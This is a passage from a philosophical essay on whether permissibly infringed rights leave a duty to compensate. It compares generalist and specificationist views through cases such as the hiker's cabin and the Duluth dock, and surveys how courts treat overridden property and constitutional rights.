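Shafer-Landau expects some generalists to say instead that the station owner has a right that nobody take his petrol without paying. He objects that this presupposes specificationism, because the right's content includes a condition. But generalists don't deny that rights can have conditions. Thomson holds that a person can have a claim to any state of affairs, including one in which a driver pays for what she takes. A generalist can also say that the station owner started with a right that nobody take his petrol and waived it for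 anyone who pays. The condition then comes from his consent rather than from weighing his interests against the driver's.

Shafer-Landau's point still has some merit. The station owner's right to payment explains why the driver owes him money, and she infringes that right only if she drives off without paying. A right can therefore explain a debt even when nobody has infringed it, and a specificationist can say that the cabin owner has a similar right. Danny Frederick, the generalist who defended rights as guides to action, disagrees about the source of the hiker's debt. In *Permissible Right-Infringement, Part 3* (2013), he holds that honouring people's rights includes making amends for permissible infringements.

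The choice between these explanations is easier if the hiker is penniless. Suppose the owner has an absolute right that nobody use his cabin without paying. A hiker who could never pay would violate it by going in, so she would have to freeze. On Frederick's account she may go in, and she then owes amends that she may be unable to make. The specificationist can reach the verdict most people would want by requiring payment only from people who can afford it, as soon as they can. But the station owner's right needs no such amendment, since he may refuse to serve a driver who has no money. The petrol station is therefore a poor model for the cabin, where the owner's terms must allow for the hiker's need.

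### Crossing a lawn to save a child

Soriano answers the petrol station example by committing generalists only to the claim that infringing a right leads to owing compensation. Shafer-Landau's other example is a counterexample to that claim. A child is drowning in a garden, and the only way to reach her in time is across the lawn next door. If generalists are right, the rescuer permissibly infringes the lawn owner's right. But surely the rescuer doesn't owe the owner compensation.

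Generalists can reply that a harmless trespass leaves no loss to repair. Thomson says that nobody owes compensation for a broken promise that causes no harm or loss, and she treats crossing a meadow the same way. Spafford's version of the compensation thesis also applies only where there is harm or loss. If the rescuer had trampled a bed of prize dahlias, it would be much less obvious that their owner should bear the loss alone.

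Soriano counts an apology as a kind of compensation, so perhaps the rescuer owes the owner one, but that would be poor evidence that the owner had a right. A considerate person might also explain why she had sprinted past someone's window, though nobody has a right against people running along the pavement.

The trolley case is a better counterexample to the compensation thesis than the lawn case. Thomson thinks the driver owes the dead workman's heirs nothing, although he infringed the workman's right not to be killed and the harm could hardly be greater. A generalist who agrees with her has to reject the compensation thesis even in Spafford's restricted form.

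Shafer-Landau draws a larger conclusion from the lawn example. He argues that infringement fully explains a debt only if it is both necessary and sufficient for one. If it is not sufficient, generalists need something else to explain why only some infringements create debts, and specificationists can appeal to it too.

The first part of this argument relies on too strict a standard for explanation. A spark helps to explain a fire even though most sparks go out, and a generalist can say that the infringement and the loss together explain the hiker's debt. The second part is correct that specificationists can cite the owner's loss. But they can't cite the infringement, so their account works only if the loss and the other circumstances create a debt without it.

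People often cause losses without owing compensation. Suppose a baker opens a better shop across the street from an old one and puts it out of business. Most people think that she owes her rival nothing, because he had no right to his customers. Generalists can easily explain why the hiker's case is different, since the hiker infringed a right and the baker didn't. A specificationist might say that the hiker used up things that belonged to somebody else, whereas the baker did not. This is a real difference, but the furniture belongs to the owner largely because he has rights over it, and the specificationist denies that he had a right to keep the hiker out. She has to explain why his ownership still affects whether the hiker owes him compensation.

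Shafer-Landau also complains, fairly, that generalists have no principle for separating infringements that create a duty to compensate from those that don't. Courts have had to make such distinctions anyway. *Compensation for Permissible Harm* (Steel, 2026) compares how the law treats people who cause harm permissibly in self-defence and in private and public emergencies. Steel thinks that some of the law's distinctions look puzzling but are justified, and that others should change.

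### The steak in the freezer

Montague supported his charge that specificationism makes such acts look morally insignificant with Thomson's case, in which someone takes a steak from a stranger's freezer to save a child. As Shafer-Landau reports the argument, if the taker infringed no right, she would have no reason to regret what she did and no need to compensate the owner, or even to explain or apologise, just as if she had taken the steak from her own freezer.

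Shafer-Landau replied that the considerations on the owner's side remain even when they do not amount to a right. In the steak case, these presumably include the facts that the owner paid for the steak, was looking forward to eating it, and does not want strangers breaking his locks.

Such facts could well explain why the taker should feel some regret. It is less clear that they could explain a debt, because many considerations leave no debt when they are outweighed. In Kiesewetter's example of the house move, the neighbour Daria has not promised to help Belma, and she owes her no apology or compensation if she goes to the theatre instead. Alan did promise, and he owes Belma something even if he stays away because his child is ill. So Shafer-Landau needs the considerations on the freezer owner's side to resemble Alan's reason to help more than Daria's.

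A specificationist can insist that they do. That would answer Montague, but then it would be hard to say what the specificationist means by denying that the owner had a right. The considerations would concern this owner in particular, and acting against them would leave something to repair, which is much of what generalists mean by an overridden right.

Kiesewetter is more cautious about compensation than Thomson. He observes that she and Feinberg both seem to assume that only a right could explain why compensation is owed, and that one can question this assumption. He also tells readers who doubt that Alan owes Belma compensation to ignore that part of his argument and rely on the other features of the promise. His case for generalism therefore doesn't depend on the infringement thesis, or even on the premise that people in Alan's position owe compensation.

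### Doubts about the debt itself

Shafer-Landau grants that the hiker owes compensation, but he says this is "not clearly true" and cites Montague. In "Rights and Duties of Compensation" (1984), Montague had denied that people owe compensation in cases of this kind. Nancy Davis responded in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* with "Rights, Permission, and Compensation" (1985), Peter Westen published a comment there, and Montague answered them both in the same journal.

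Spafford counts Davis as a supporter of the compensation thesis and attributes to her the worry that it would be unfair for the holder of a right to bear the cost of someone else's infringement. One natural way to develop this worry is to say that whoever benefits should pay. But the person who infringes a right is not always the one who benefits. For example, the child gets the steak, while the person who broke into the freezer gets nothing. Spafford attributes a similar argument to Montague's reply.

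This counts against the idea that the infringer alone must pay. It doesn't show that the owner should go uncompensated, since he could reasonably ask the child's parents to pay. It also doesn't affect the cabin case, in which the hiker both infringes the right and benefits.

Davis's worry raises a different problem for generalists. It seems unfair for the hiker to survive at the owner's expense, which is a good reason to think that she owes him something. But it might be just as unfair if his right had never covered the blizzard. If fairness alone shows that she owes him money, an infringed right is not needed to explain the debt. Generalists therefore have to argue that her surviving at his expense is unfair because he had a right that she stay out. The baker's case gives this some support, because her gain at her rival's expense does not seem unfair in the same way.

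Montague criticizes specificationists for leaving no room for compensation, yet he doubts that anyone owes it. These positions are consistent, because he can instead cite the need for regret or an explanation as evidence that a right was infringed. But that need is weaker evidence than a debt of compensation would be, and a specificationist can accept that the taker should regret the owner's loss.

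The argument over compensation resumed in 2008, when Botterell's *In Defence of Infringement* maintained that Oberdiek's attack on Thomson's distinction between infringing and violating a right had failed. Oberdiek replied that he was not persuaded.

A generalist who argues from the fact of compensation that rights can be permissibly infringed has to show that no other explanation of the debt is as good, so a specificationist needs only one alternative that works. Oberdiek allows for such an alternative when he says that the hiker's debt might have some basis other than the owner's property right.

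*Explaining Compensatory Duties* (*Legal Theory*, 2010) rejects attempts to derive duties to compensate from either infringements of rights or breaches of a duty not to harm. It instead proposes a single duty either to avoid harming someone or to compensate for the harm, which suits neither side especially well. Thomson had objected to a similar proposal about promises, arguing that breaking a promise and paying for the damage is not normally good enough.

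### Spafford's trilemma

Spafford argues that rights theorists should give up the compensation thesis, relying on two cases in which someone makes an innocent mistake. In one, the recipient trusts an email sent by a computer glitch, and its supposed sender suffers a great loss as a result.

The other, which he adapts from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, concerns a woman whose identical twin is a notorious mass murderer. The woman does not know that her twin is on a killing spree. When her car breaks down, she walks up to a stranger to ask for help. The stranger has seen the twin's face on the news and knocks the woman unconscious before she can say anything. She suffers significant harm as a result.

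Spafford holds that the recipient and the stranger both wrong their victims, who had claims against what they did, but that neither is to blame. He assumes that a person acts blamelessly if the evidence she has, and any further evidence she should have gathered, suggests that her act is permissible. The recipient could have telephoned to check the email, but was not negligent in trusting it.

Three claims about these cases then conflict:

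1. The person who makes the mistake wrongs the victim.
2. The compensation thesis is true.
3. It would be unfair to make a blameless person bear the costs of her mistake, and any theory that requires this is unacceptable.

Claims (1) and (2) together require her to pay, which (3) rules out. Spafford considers giving up each of them.

Someone who gives up (1) must say that the victims had no claim. But the victims did not consent. Theories of consent disagree about whether it is a state of mind, communication or some combination, but the supposed sender of the email has neither changed her mind nor communicated anything. Nor did either victim do anything that could plausibly forfeit her claim. Even Jonathan Quong, who believes that a person's claims depend partly on other people's beliefs, thinks that she can lose a claim only by acting in certain ways.

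A specificationist might say that the claims contained exceptions. Perhaps the woman had a claim that nobody knock her unconscious unless he was justified in believing she was about to kill him. Spafford finds this misguided. Specificationists add exceptions to explain why acts like the hiker's are permissible, but he thinks it is impermissible to knock out an innocent woman who needs help with her car. If she had no claim against being knocked out, nothing would make it impermissible. The same objection applies if she had a claim but lost it involuntarily.

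A specificationist could reply that the stranger did act permissibly, because what people may do depends on their evidence. The exception would then apply. But this reply implies that the woman had no claim against the blow just because of a news report about her sister, which is hard to believe.

Her better option is to accept (1). If the stranger acted impermissibly, a specificationist can agree that he violated the woman's right and then decide separately whether he owes her anything. Shafer-Landau says that specificationism by itself implies no particular view about compensation. So although specification does not resolve the trilemma, the trilemma is not an objection to specificationism.

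The philosopher Renée Jorgensen rejects (3). She accepts that charging a blameless person seems unfair, but points out that somebody has to bear the cost, and that leaving it with the victim would be less fair because the person who made the mistake at least chose to act. Some people are also more likely than others to suffer blameless infringements, perhaps because a social convention makes others misread what they say. If victims had to bear the costs, these people would pay repeatedly. Spafford replies that she overlooks the option of sharing the cost equally, which he thinks is fairer than charging either person for all of it.

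This leaves (2), which he rejects. His second argument against it draws on *luck egalitarianism*, the theory that people should be equally well off unless the worse-off have made choices that justify the difference. On the version he prefers, nobody should end up worse off than others because of costs she was not to blame for, but the compensation thesis can leave someone worse off in this way.

The claims in Spafford's trilemma conflict less clearly than they appear to. He defines the compensation thesis as requiring only partial compensation, and his examples involve just two people. If they share the cost equally, the one who made the mistake pays the victim half of it, which is partial compensation. To get a conflict, he has to rely on full compensation, or on the part of the thesis that makes the duty hers alone. In a larger population, equal sharing would require everyone to contribute,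 and she would owe no more than a bystander.

That raises the question of what difference it makes that the victim had a claim. Spafford imagines someone running in a safe neighbourhood who is bitten by a coyote that has just escaped from a zoo. He thinks other people should share her costs too, although she has not infringed anyone's rights. He replies that a person who blamelessly infringes a claim still has a duty to apologise, which the runner does not. He also suggests that apologising may teach people more than paying does, because they can pay without understanding what they did wrong but cannot properly apologise without understanding it.

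### Innocent mistakes and known emergencies

The hiker makes no such mistake, and she can see what the owner will lose if she burns his chairs. She also acts permissibly, whereas the people in Spafford's cases do not. Claim (3) is plausible for them because they had good reason to think they were not imposing losses on anyone entitled to object. It is much less plausible for the hiker, who saves her own life by using things she knows are not hers.

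So the trilemma refutes, at most, a compensation thesis that applies to every infringement. A generalist can instead hold that people owe compensation when they knowingly infringe a right and so cause a loss. Spafford comes close to suggesting this himself. He says that Thomson and Frederick escape his argument because they already make exceptions for blameless infringements, and that his article can give a principled reason for those exceptions. The hiker is also blameless in the ordinary sense, so the exception has to be limited to people who reasonably think they are infringing no right.

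Another fallback position is to limit compensation to foreseeable losses. *Responsibility and Compensation Rights* considers whether someone who intrudes on a right owes full compensation, or only as much as her responsibility for the harm warrants. Her responsibility depends partly on whether she could have foreseen the harm. This limit doesn't deal neatly with the mistaken identity case, because the stranger can foresee that a blow to the head will hurt, but not that the person he hits has done nothing to deserve it.

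Spafford's duty to apologise does not carry over easily to emergencies either. It fits the stranger, who did something he should not have done and would have avoided had he known the facts. The hiker, however, would break the window again. She can say she is sorry about the damage, but if an apology includes admitting that one acted wrongly, she has nothing to apologise for. A generalist who stopped relying on compensation and appealed only to apology would therefore have little evidence that the cabin owner still had a right during the storm.

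The argument from luck egalitarianism might apply to the cabin case, depending on how one states it. At one point Spafford says that a person can lose her equal share only if her evidence suggests that her act will create costs that someone has to bear. The hiker's evidence suggests this, so under this version the owner may charge her for everything. Elsewhere he says that the person must be to blame for the costs, and the hiker is not. She would then owe the owner for only part of what she burned, and he would have to bear some of the cost of her survival.

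## Other grounds for a duty to compensate

Even if the hiker infringed the owner's right, the infringement doesn't settle how much she owes him. Spafford illustrates this with a trespasser who causes a landowner serious emotional distress. The infringement may explain why the trespasser owes something, but it can't explain why she owes $1,000 and not $5. To explain the amount, we need a view about how well off the two of them should be afterwards, and that view might explain the debt without appeal to an infringed right.

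Suppose two rescuers destroy $300 worth of an absent owner's goods because that is the only way to save a stranger's life. If they owe the owner full compensation, they pay him $300 between them. If his right has an exception for rescues, and nothing else gives anyone a reason to pay, he gets nothing. Philosophers have proposed several grounds for payment besides the infringement, and they disagree about who should pay and how much.

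### A right to be paid

The simplest option for a specificationist is to include a compensation clause in the owner's right, so that the rescuers respect the right if they pay.

Thomson accepted a right of this kind in 1977. She thought the owner of the locked box had it in addition to the simpler right that nobody break into the box without his consent. The child's need overrides the simpler right. The right to reimbursement is probably more stringent, and rescuers who took the drug and then refused to pay would violate it. She doubted that even this right was infinitely stringent, but didn't say what would override it. So generalists can accept compensation clauses too. They disagree with specificationists about whether the owner also has the simpler right.

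A clause that mentioned only payment would permit too much. A family who wanted a weekend in the mountains could break into the cabin whenever they were willing to cover the damage. Thomson objected to building payment into promises on the same ground in 1990, arguing that paying is not normally as good as performing. Loren Lomasky gives an example in "Compensation and the Bounds of Rights", a chapter of Chapman's *Compensatory Justice* (1991). A commercial shelter next to the cabin charges about ten times what the hiker would owe for damaging the cabin. She can afford the shelter, but she breaks into the cabin and pays its owner triple damages. She saves money and he ends up better off, yet Lomasky thinks she has wronged him.

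The clause must therefore say that nobody may use the cabin except in an emergency, and that anyone who uses it in an emergency must pay. Frederick finds such rights contrived. He says Wellman replaces the owner's ordinary right with a "compensation right" during the blizzard. If the hiker is too poor to pay, the owner has a "latent" compensation right, which takes effect if she ever has the money. Frederick compares these additions to the extra circles that early astronomers added to the planets' orbits whenever an observation didn't fit. Mark Friedman, who debated the point with him online, argued that the additions aren't arbitrary, since they all follow from the idea that nobody who acts permissibly infringes a right.

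Friedman's reply is fair, but it doesn't explain why the hiker owes compensation. The clause states what the hiker owes, but the reason for owing it must come from outside the clause.

Frederick argues mainly against Gerald Gaus, who held that in the blizzard the owner's ordinary right turns into a "liability-right", a right that the hiker not raid the cabin without compensating him. Frederick objects that this omits the "moral dynamic" of wronging someone and then making amends. On the generalist view, the owner can say afterwards that the hiker permissibly wronged him and later made amends. On Gaus's view, if she paid, he would have to say that she never wronged him, and until she paid he wouldn't know whether she had.

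Frederick concedes that the two views can agree about everything the hiker may and must do. He thinks only the generalist describes the episode correctly, but this isn't obvious. A lender also has to wait until a loan is due to find out whether the borrower will wrong him, and nobody finds that strange. Gaus may also have had a reason for leaving out the wronging. In his chapter of the 1991 collection, he distinguishes harms, which money can repair, from wrongs, which show disrespect for a person and can't be put right with money. A hiker who breaks in only to survive, and who pays as soon as she can, doesn't seem to show the owner any disrespect. Frederick thinks she should at least acknowledge having wronged him. Friedman suggests a specificationist could include this duty in the right too, which again would record the duty without explaining it.

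Lomasky considers and rejects the idea that the hiker owes compensation because the owner would have agreed to a bargain. If she had been able to telephone him, she could have offered a reasonable sum for the use of the cabin, and almost anyone would have accepted. But even if someone knows that you would gladly let him paint a moustache on your portrait of Immanuel Kant for $10,000, he may not put the money in your account and start painting. Nor does the hiker's permission depend on the owner's likely consent. She may go in even if a sign on the door forbids entry in an emergency, and presumably she would still have to pay the owner for his window.

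### Sharing the cost of a rescue

Thomson gives a different reason for compensating at the end of her 1977 paper. She imagines a state of eleven people, one of whom will die without a certain drug. Eight of the others want to save him and could, but they would have barely enough left for themselves. The remaining two have plenty of the drug and refuse to give any. Thomson thinks it would be unfair to leave the whole burden to the eight. Since either of the two could easily supply the drug, the community can meet the need with little sacrifice, and it would be indecent not to. The citizens therefore have to meet it, and they should share the burden fairly, as with any project they have to carry out.

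She then returns to the locked box and remarks that fair sharing "cuts both ways". The rescuers may not leave the owner with the whole cost of saving the child, but they need not bear all of it themselves. They have to pay him only enough to make his loss equal to each of theirs. In the example with $300 of goods, the owner and the two rescuers should each bear $100, so the rescuers together pay him $200.

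The amount depends partly on what the rescuers themselves have lost, which would be irrelevant to ordinary compensation. Suppose one of them also ruined a $150 coat. The rescue then cost $450, and each of the three should bear $150. The rescuer with the ruined coat has already done so, and the other pays the owner $150. If each rescuer had instead lost $600, the total would be $1,500 and each share would be $500. The owner, who was out of town the whole time, would then owe each of them $100. Thomson doesn't discuss such a case. It seems odd that he should owe money just because the goods were his, when his neighbours owe nothing.

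That raises the question of who should share the burden. Lomasky asks this about the proposal to split the hiker's costs between her and the owner, since many other people are just as innocent. Spafford mentions a proposal by Adina Preda that would help. Preda suggests that in some cases where a person can't enforce one claim without infringing another, everyone who had a duty to satisfy the enforced claim should share the cost. If the stranger had a claim to rescue against the whole town, the whole town should contribute to the $300.

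Thomson's example of the eleven citizens supports the same conclusion. She doesn't insist that they contribute equally, and would accept a proportional tax under which the two with plenty of the drug supply nearly all of it. By the same reasoning, a poor owner might have to bear less than $100.

This argument is a problem for Thomson's case that the rescuers infringed a right. The two citizens who refused to help had taken nothing from anyone, yet she thinks that they should contribute. So a person can owe a share of the cost of a rescue without having infringed a right. If the rescuers' payment to the owner is only their share of the cost, it is not good evidence that they infringed a right. Thomson could answer that the owner's loss counts as a contribution only because the goods were his. But specificationists agree that the goods were his, and deny only that he had a right against the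 rescuers in this emergency.

### Paying for what one gains

Equal sharing seems less fair when the person who destroys the goods is saving herself. Lomasky tries to explain why the hiker should bear the whole cost. Montague objects that it would be extremely implausible for her to owe the same compensation as a vandal, when only the vandal has done wrong. Lomasky replies that once the furniture has burned, some innocent person has to bear the loss, so morality can't require that innocent people never do. He thinks a detached observer might then split the loss evenly, but that neither the hiker nor the owner has any reason to adopt the observer's point of view.

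Lomasky instead thinks of people as "project pursuers", each with ends that give her reasons other people don't share. The owner can admit that the hiker had overwhelming reason to use his cabin and still tell her that "those are your reasons, not mine". Burning the furniture advanced her projects and set his back. Lomasky adds the principle that if either a person or others could provide something she needs, she is responsible for providing it. The hiker couldn't provide her own shelter during the storm, but she can pay for it afterwards, and she has every reason to think her life was worth the price of some chairs.

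In the $300 example, the stranger gained and the rescuers did not, so by this reasoning the stranger should pay. *Permissible Rights Infringements, Benefits, and Compensation* (2021) holds that people who benefit from a permissible infringement have a special duty to alleviate the victim's harm. It rejects two existing defences of this view, the Beneficiary Pays Principle and the Fairness Principle, and bases the stringency of the duty on the "morally tragic relationship" between victim and beneficiary.

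In *Compensation & Proportionality in War*, Bazargan-Forward assigns the duty to people who both benefit from an infringement and either commit or authorize it. The hiker meets these conditions, but nobody in the $300 example does. The chapter concerns countries that fight just wars and protect their own people's rights at the expense of civilians. Bazargan-Forward adds that if a country suspects beforehand that it will wrongly fail to compensate those civilians, the war is substantially harder to justify. Thomson's right to reimbursement has a similar implication, since people who know that they won't pay for the drug have a weaker case for taking it.

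The owner might also have a claim to payment even though the person who destroyed his goods doesn't have to pay. Eggert (2024), in *Compensating beneficiaries*, discusses soldiers who intervene to stop atrocities and unintentionally harm some innocent people. She argues that these people can have claims to compensation even if they owe their lives to the intervention. She thinks we should sometimes compare a victim's position with what would have happened if people had acted as they ought to, rather than with what would in fact have happened otherwise. A natural way to apply this is to imagine that the killers had left a village alone, in which case an injured villager would have needed no rescue and suffered no injury. Eggert holds that because the soldiers acted permissibly, the duty to compensate the villager need not fall on them. One could likewise say that the owner should get all $300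 back, but not from the rescuers.

It is harder to say what Lomasky's argument implies about the villager, because the soldiers advanced her projects too. His argument also can't rely on gain alone, because the baker who opened a better shop advanced her projects at her rival's expense and owes him nothing. So the hiker's gain may help determine who pays for the owner's loss, but it doesn't explain why anyone must compensate the owner and not the failed shopkeeper.

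### Doing the next best thing

The legal philosopher John Gardner explained duties of compensation by arguing that the reason behind a duty outlasts the breach and becomes a reason to do the next best thing. He called this the *continuity thesis*. In his example, which Spafford discusses, a passenger forgets to pay her bus fare. She can no longer pay before riding, but part of the reason for paying was to help keep the bus company running, and she can still do that by posting a cheque. On related views, the duty or the victim's right also continues. Sandy Steel's "Compensation and Continuity" (2020) examines this family of views.

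Gardner was explaining what people owe after breaching a duty, but the idea extends easily to emergencies. The rescuers had a reason to leave the owner's goods alone, but the stranger's danger outweighed it. Once the stranger is safe, the danger he was in gives them no reason to leave the owner $300 poorer. They couldn't have respected the owner's interest in his goods without letting the stranger die, but they can serve that interest now by paying the owner.

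Spafford objects that some duties may rest on reasons that compensation can't serve. Someone who reveals a friend's secret, for example, can't make it private again by paying. His more serious objection concerns who has to pay. All the passengers have a reason to keep the buses running, so if one of them forgets her fare, any of the others could serve that reason just as well by posting a cheque. Similarly, everyone in town had a reason not to destroy the owner's goods. If that reason now supports paying him, it seems to apply to a bystander as much as to the rescuers. One could reply that the rescuers have a special reason because they destroyed the goods. Spafford thinks this begs the question, since the thesis was supposed to explain why the people who caused the loss are the ones who have to pay for it.

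The objection works well against the bus example, because anyone could help to keep the company running. It is less convincing where the reason concerns a person's own conduct. Only Alan promised to help Belma move, so if he lets her down, nobody else has a broken promise to make up for. Each person might also have a reason not to destroy the owner's goods *herself*, which the bystander has fully complied with. Spafford would probably answer that this just builds the conclusion into the reason. But people do seem to have reasons of this kind. Someone who breaks a neighbour's window has more to make up for than someone who watches a hailstorm break it.

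### Dividing the loss equally

If nothing singles out the rescuers, perhaps everyone should pay. Spafford holds that when nobody is to blame for a loss, everyone should bear an equal part of it. If *n* people who are otherwise equally well off share a loss of *x*, each bears *x*/*n*. The runner whom the escaped coyote bit would be compensated, but someone who wrestled a coyote for fun would not.

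Suppose the owner, the two rescuers and the stranger are the only people. Each bears $75 of the $300 loss, so the owner receives $225. In a town of 1,000 equally well-off people, each would bear 30 cents and he would receive $299.70. In a large group, then, he receives nearly full compensation, but hardly any of it comes from the people who destroyed his goods.

These figures assume that the rescuers don't become liable for the whole cost by knowingly imposing it. Spafford borrows his account of costly choices from Jens Damgaard Thaysen and Andreas Albertsen, who hold that a choice generates a cost only if it leaves less total advantage than some alternative would have. Saving a life at a price of $300 leaves more total advantage than not saving it, so the rescuers' choice doesn't generate a cost in this sense. On this reading, the rescuers and the hiker each bear only an equal share of the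 loss.

Equal division gives the owner exactly what he would get if a falling tree had crushed his goods. Lomasky objects to a similar proposal, that a social insurance fund could just as well compensate the victims of wrongdoing. He says a person whose shop is destroyed by a meteor has had bad luck, whereas a person whose windows are smashed by a vandal has a complaint against the vandal. This objection has less force in the $300 example, where the rescuers did nothing wrong. Someone who thinks the owner has no complaint against them may be happy for the whole town to pay.

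Defenders of private property will have a deeper disagreement with Spafford, because his theory gives people only luck egalitarian claims over resources and no ordinary property claims. If that theory is correct, the cabin's owner may never have had the right that specificationists and generalists disagree about.

### What each theory of rights can use

Of the possible grounds for paying the owner, only some require him to have had a right that the rescuers leave his goods alone.

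| Ground | Who pays | What the owner receives | Does it require a right against the rescuers' act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation clause | The rescuers | $300 | No, only a right to be paid |
| Sharing the cost of the rescue (Thomson) | The rescuers, $100 each | $200 | No |
| Gain to one's projects (Lomasky) | The stranger | $300 | Perhaps, to separate this loss from a failed shopkeeper's |
| Continuity (Gardner) | The rescuers, or possibly anyone | $300 | Only if a right or duty is what continues |
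| Equal division among four people (Spafford) | The rescuers and the stranger, $75 each | $225 | No |
| None: the right has a bare exception | Nobody | $0 | No |

A generalist can use any of the five grounds. But if fair sharing or equal division would require the payment anyway, the payment is little evidence of an overridden right. Generalists are better off saying that the owner's right against the rescuers continues throughout the emergency, which would make it natural for him to demand from them the closest available substitute for what it protected.

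A specificationist can't say this, because she thinks the owner had no such right during the emergency, but she can say that the reasons on his side still applied. If property exists partly to let people make plans, as Oberdiek suggests, then an owner who gets his $300 back can carry on with his plans. In the 1991 collection, Robert Goodin defends compensation in general because it lets people plan their lives reliably. Elizabeth Anderson replies there that reliance is only one of several justifications. Reliance also can't fully explain why the owner should be paid, since the failed shopkeeper had plans too.

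Specificationists who follow Wellman think that the owner's claim is absent only while the emergency lasts, so they could adopt most of Lomasky's account of compensation. Lomasky says that the hiker infringes the owner's right, but he also describes the emergency as a "temporary suspension" of rights. On his account, when the emergency ends, each person again has reason to respect what belongs to the other, and this may include compensating for earlier losses. Wellman's followers would still have to explain how a right that didn't apply during the emergency could later require someone to pay for what she did then.

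Prima facie theorists have a similar difficulty. Lomasky gives the example of an heir who has a prima facie right to an estate. If the dead person's creditors have prior claims to the money, they can take it without owing the heir anything, even gratitude. A prima facie theorist who thinks that the rescuers should pay has to explain why the owner is owed compensation when the heir is not. The obvious difference is that the goods already belonged to the owner, whereas the money never fully belonged to the heir. But that difference is hard to explain without giving the owner more than a provisional right.

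## Compensation for overridden rights in law

When someone was right to damage another person's property, courts order them to pay for it in some cases and not in others. If an overridden right always left a debt, and the law roughly followed morality, courts would order payment every time. Their rulings are imperfect evidence about morality, since a legislature might leave a real debt unenforced because lawsuits are expensive, or because it wants firefighters to act without hesitating. But the law deals with many more kinds of right than the cabin owner's.

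### The ship at the dock

On 27 November 1905 the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a private dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a storm began. By ten that night, when the crew finished unloading, the wind had reached fifty miles an hour and was still rising. They signalled for a tug, but none could come, so they kept the ship tied up and replaced any line that broke or wore thin, sometimes with a larger one. The waves kept lifting the ship and throwing it against the dock, causing damage that a jury put at $500.

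In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), the Supreme Court of Minnesota agreed with the shipowner that the crew had acted prudently and that leaving the dock during the storm would have been reckless. It still made the shipowner pay for the damage to the dock, because the crew had saved the ship at the dock's expense by deliberately holding it there. If the ship had been disabled and drifted into the dock, its owner would have owed nothing. The majority compared the case to a starving man who takes food without moral guilt but must pay for it when he can. Two judges dissented. They thought the damage was an unavoidable accident, and that people who build docks and contract with ships take the risk of storms. They also thought it strange that liability should depend on the crew's having replaced some ropes.

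A generalist will say that the dock's owners had a claim that nobody damage it, and that the danger to the ship overrode this claim without extinguishing it. On this view, the shipowner owed $500 because the crew had infringed the claim, though permissibly. A specificationist can say that the owners had only a claim that nobody use their dock in a storm *without paying for the damage*. On this view, tying up the ship infringed no claim, though the shipowner would have violated the owners' claim by refusing to pay.

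Some of the opinion's language favours the specificationist. The majority wrote that the storm had "suspended" the ordinary rules of property, and they relied on an earlier Vermont case, *Ploof v. Putnam*, in which a dock owner had to pay after his employee untied a boat that was sheltering there. But even if a dock owner may not send a boat away in a storm, he may still have a claim that it leave, because people can have claims that they may not enforce by every available means, as Thomson's plastic flamingo example showed.

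Both theories support the same $500 payment, so the judgment, which determines only who pays whom and how much, can't settle which is right. They disagree about whether a shipowner who had paid in full would still have infringed a right, and the court didn't need to decide that. The example of the disabled ship doesn't settle it either, because its crew would not have done anything to infringe the dock owners' claim or made use of the dock. Lomasky could explain the payment without choosing between the two theories, by pointing out that the shipowner gained at the dock owners' expense.

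### Rights that nobody pays for

When a state takes a farmer's field for a road, it has to pay him. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "just compensation", and most industrial democracies have similar rules. Schauer sees this as a legal example of a moral remainder, in which the state rightly overrides the farmer's property right but the right persists and produces a debt. He is puzzled that hardly any other right works this way, and gives several examples:

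- A speaker who has done nothing wrong faces an audience that is about to riot. The police must first try to control the audience, but if that fails they may stop the speech.
- A judge closes part of a criminal trial to protect the identities of undercover officers, although the defendant has a right to a public trial and may be slightly more likely to be convicted in a closed one.
- Barbara Grutter would probably have got into the University of Michigan's law school but for its affirmative action policy. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that the interest in diversity justified the policy. (It has since ruled against such policies.)

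None of these people has a legal right to redress. Schauer deliberately leaves out people whose own conduct led to the restriction, since one could say they brought it on themselves.

Courts can evidently put some figure on these losses, since they award damages when officials *wrongly* deny the same rights. In one case, a Florida jury assessed the harm to a public official at $22,000 after a newspaper negligently published a false report about him. The Supreme Court overturned the award in 1971 because, to protect the press, it requires officials to prove more than negligence. The official received no compensation for the damage to his reputation, which he bore for the public's benefit.

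A specificationist has a quick answer to the puzzle: the speaker never had a right to address an audience that was about to riot. Schauer rejects this answer partly because of how constitutions and treaties describe rights. Many contain a limitation clause like the one in the Canadian Charter. The European Convention on Human Rights allows restrictions on expression that are "necessary in a democratic society", and South Africa's constitution allows "reasonable and justifiable" limits. Schauer thinks these documents describe general rights that the state may sometimes override. American courts reach much the same result without a limitation clause.

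Courts tend to apply such clauses this way. Ferreres Comella, in *Beyond the Principle of Proportionality*, explains that judges first interpret what a right covers and only then ask whether the state may restrict it. A law against murder doesn't restrict anyone's right to liberty, because that right, sensibly interpreted, never included killing people. Imprisoning a murderer does restrict his liberty, though the state is justified in doing so. So lawyers treat some limits as part of a right's content and others as grounds for overriding it, and they talk about the second kind much as generalists do. A specificationist could reply that the two steps only determine who has to prove what. The speaker has to show that the police stopped her speech, the police have to show why, and only then is it clear what she was really entitled to. This reading of the clauses is possible, but it isn't the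 most natural one.

Schauer also shares other generalists' worry that specified rights can't guide people. He adds that general rights can adapt to situations their drafters didn't foresee, and he borrows a comparison from the philosopher Willard Quine, who observed that a painter can represent things more precisely by mixing a few colours than a mosaic worker can with a limited set of tiles. This adaptability is a good reason for drafters to prefer general wording, but a specificationist who regards general rights as useful shorthand can accept it.

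### Property owners who get nothing

Property is less of an exception than the puzzle suggests. *Per Se Non-Takings*, a 2025 article, sorts the many situations in which American courts refuse compensation to owners as a matter of course into two classes. In the first, courts regard the limit on the owner as part of ownership itself. For example, an owner has no claim to compensation when the state stops him from creating a nuisance, because he never had a right to create one. In the second, everyone agrees that the owner had a property right, but courts hold that some public need excuses the state from paying. This class includes destroying buildings to stop a fire, as well as many actions for public health, policing and national security.

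The law therefore contains something like specified rights and something like overridden ones, and owners may go uncompensated in either case. The second class is awkward for generalists. The owner of a house that officials destroy to make a firebreak is as innocent as the dock owners in Duluth and may lose far more. One could reply that the house would probably have burned anyway, so its owner lost little.

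Los Angeles police chased an armed fugitive into Carlos Pena's shop and, after a thirteen-hour standoff, fired dozens of tear gas canisters through its walls, door, roof and windows. In *Pena v. City of Los Angeles* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled that the Constitution did not entitle Pena to compensation from the city. The Supreme Court has so far left open who should pay in such cases, according to Reason's *Police destroyed their homes and businesses* (2026).

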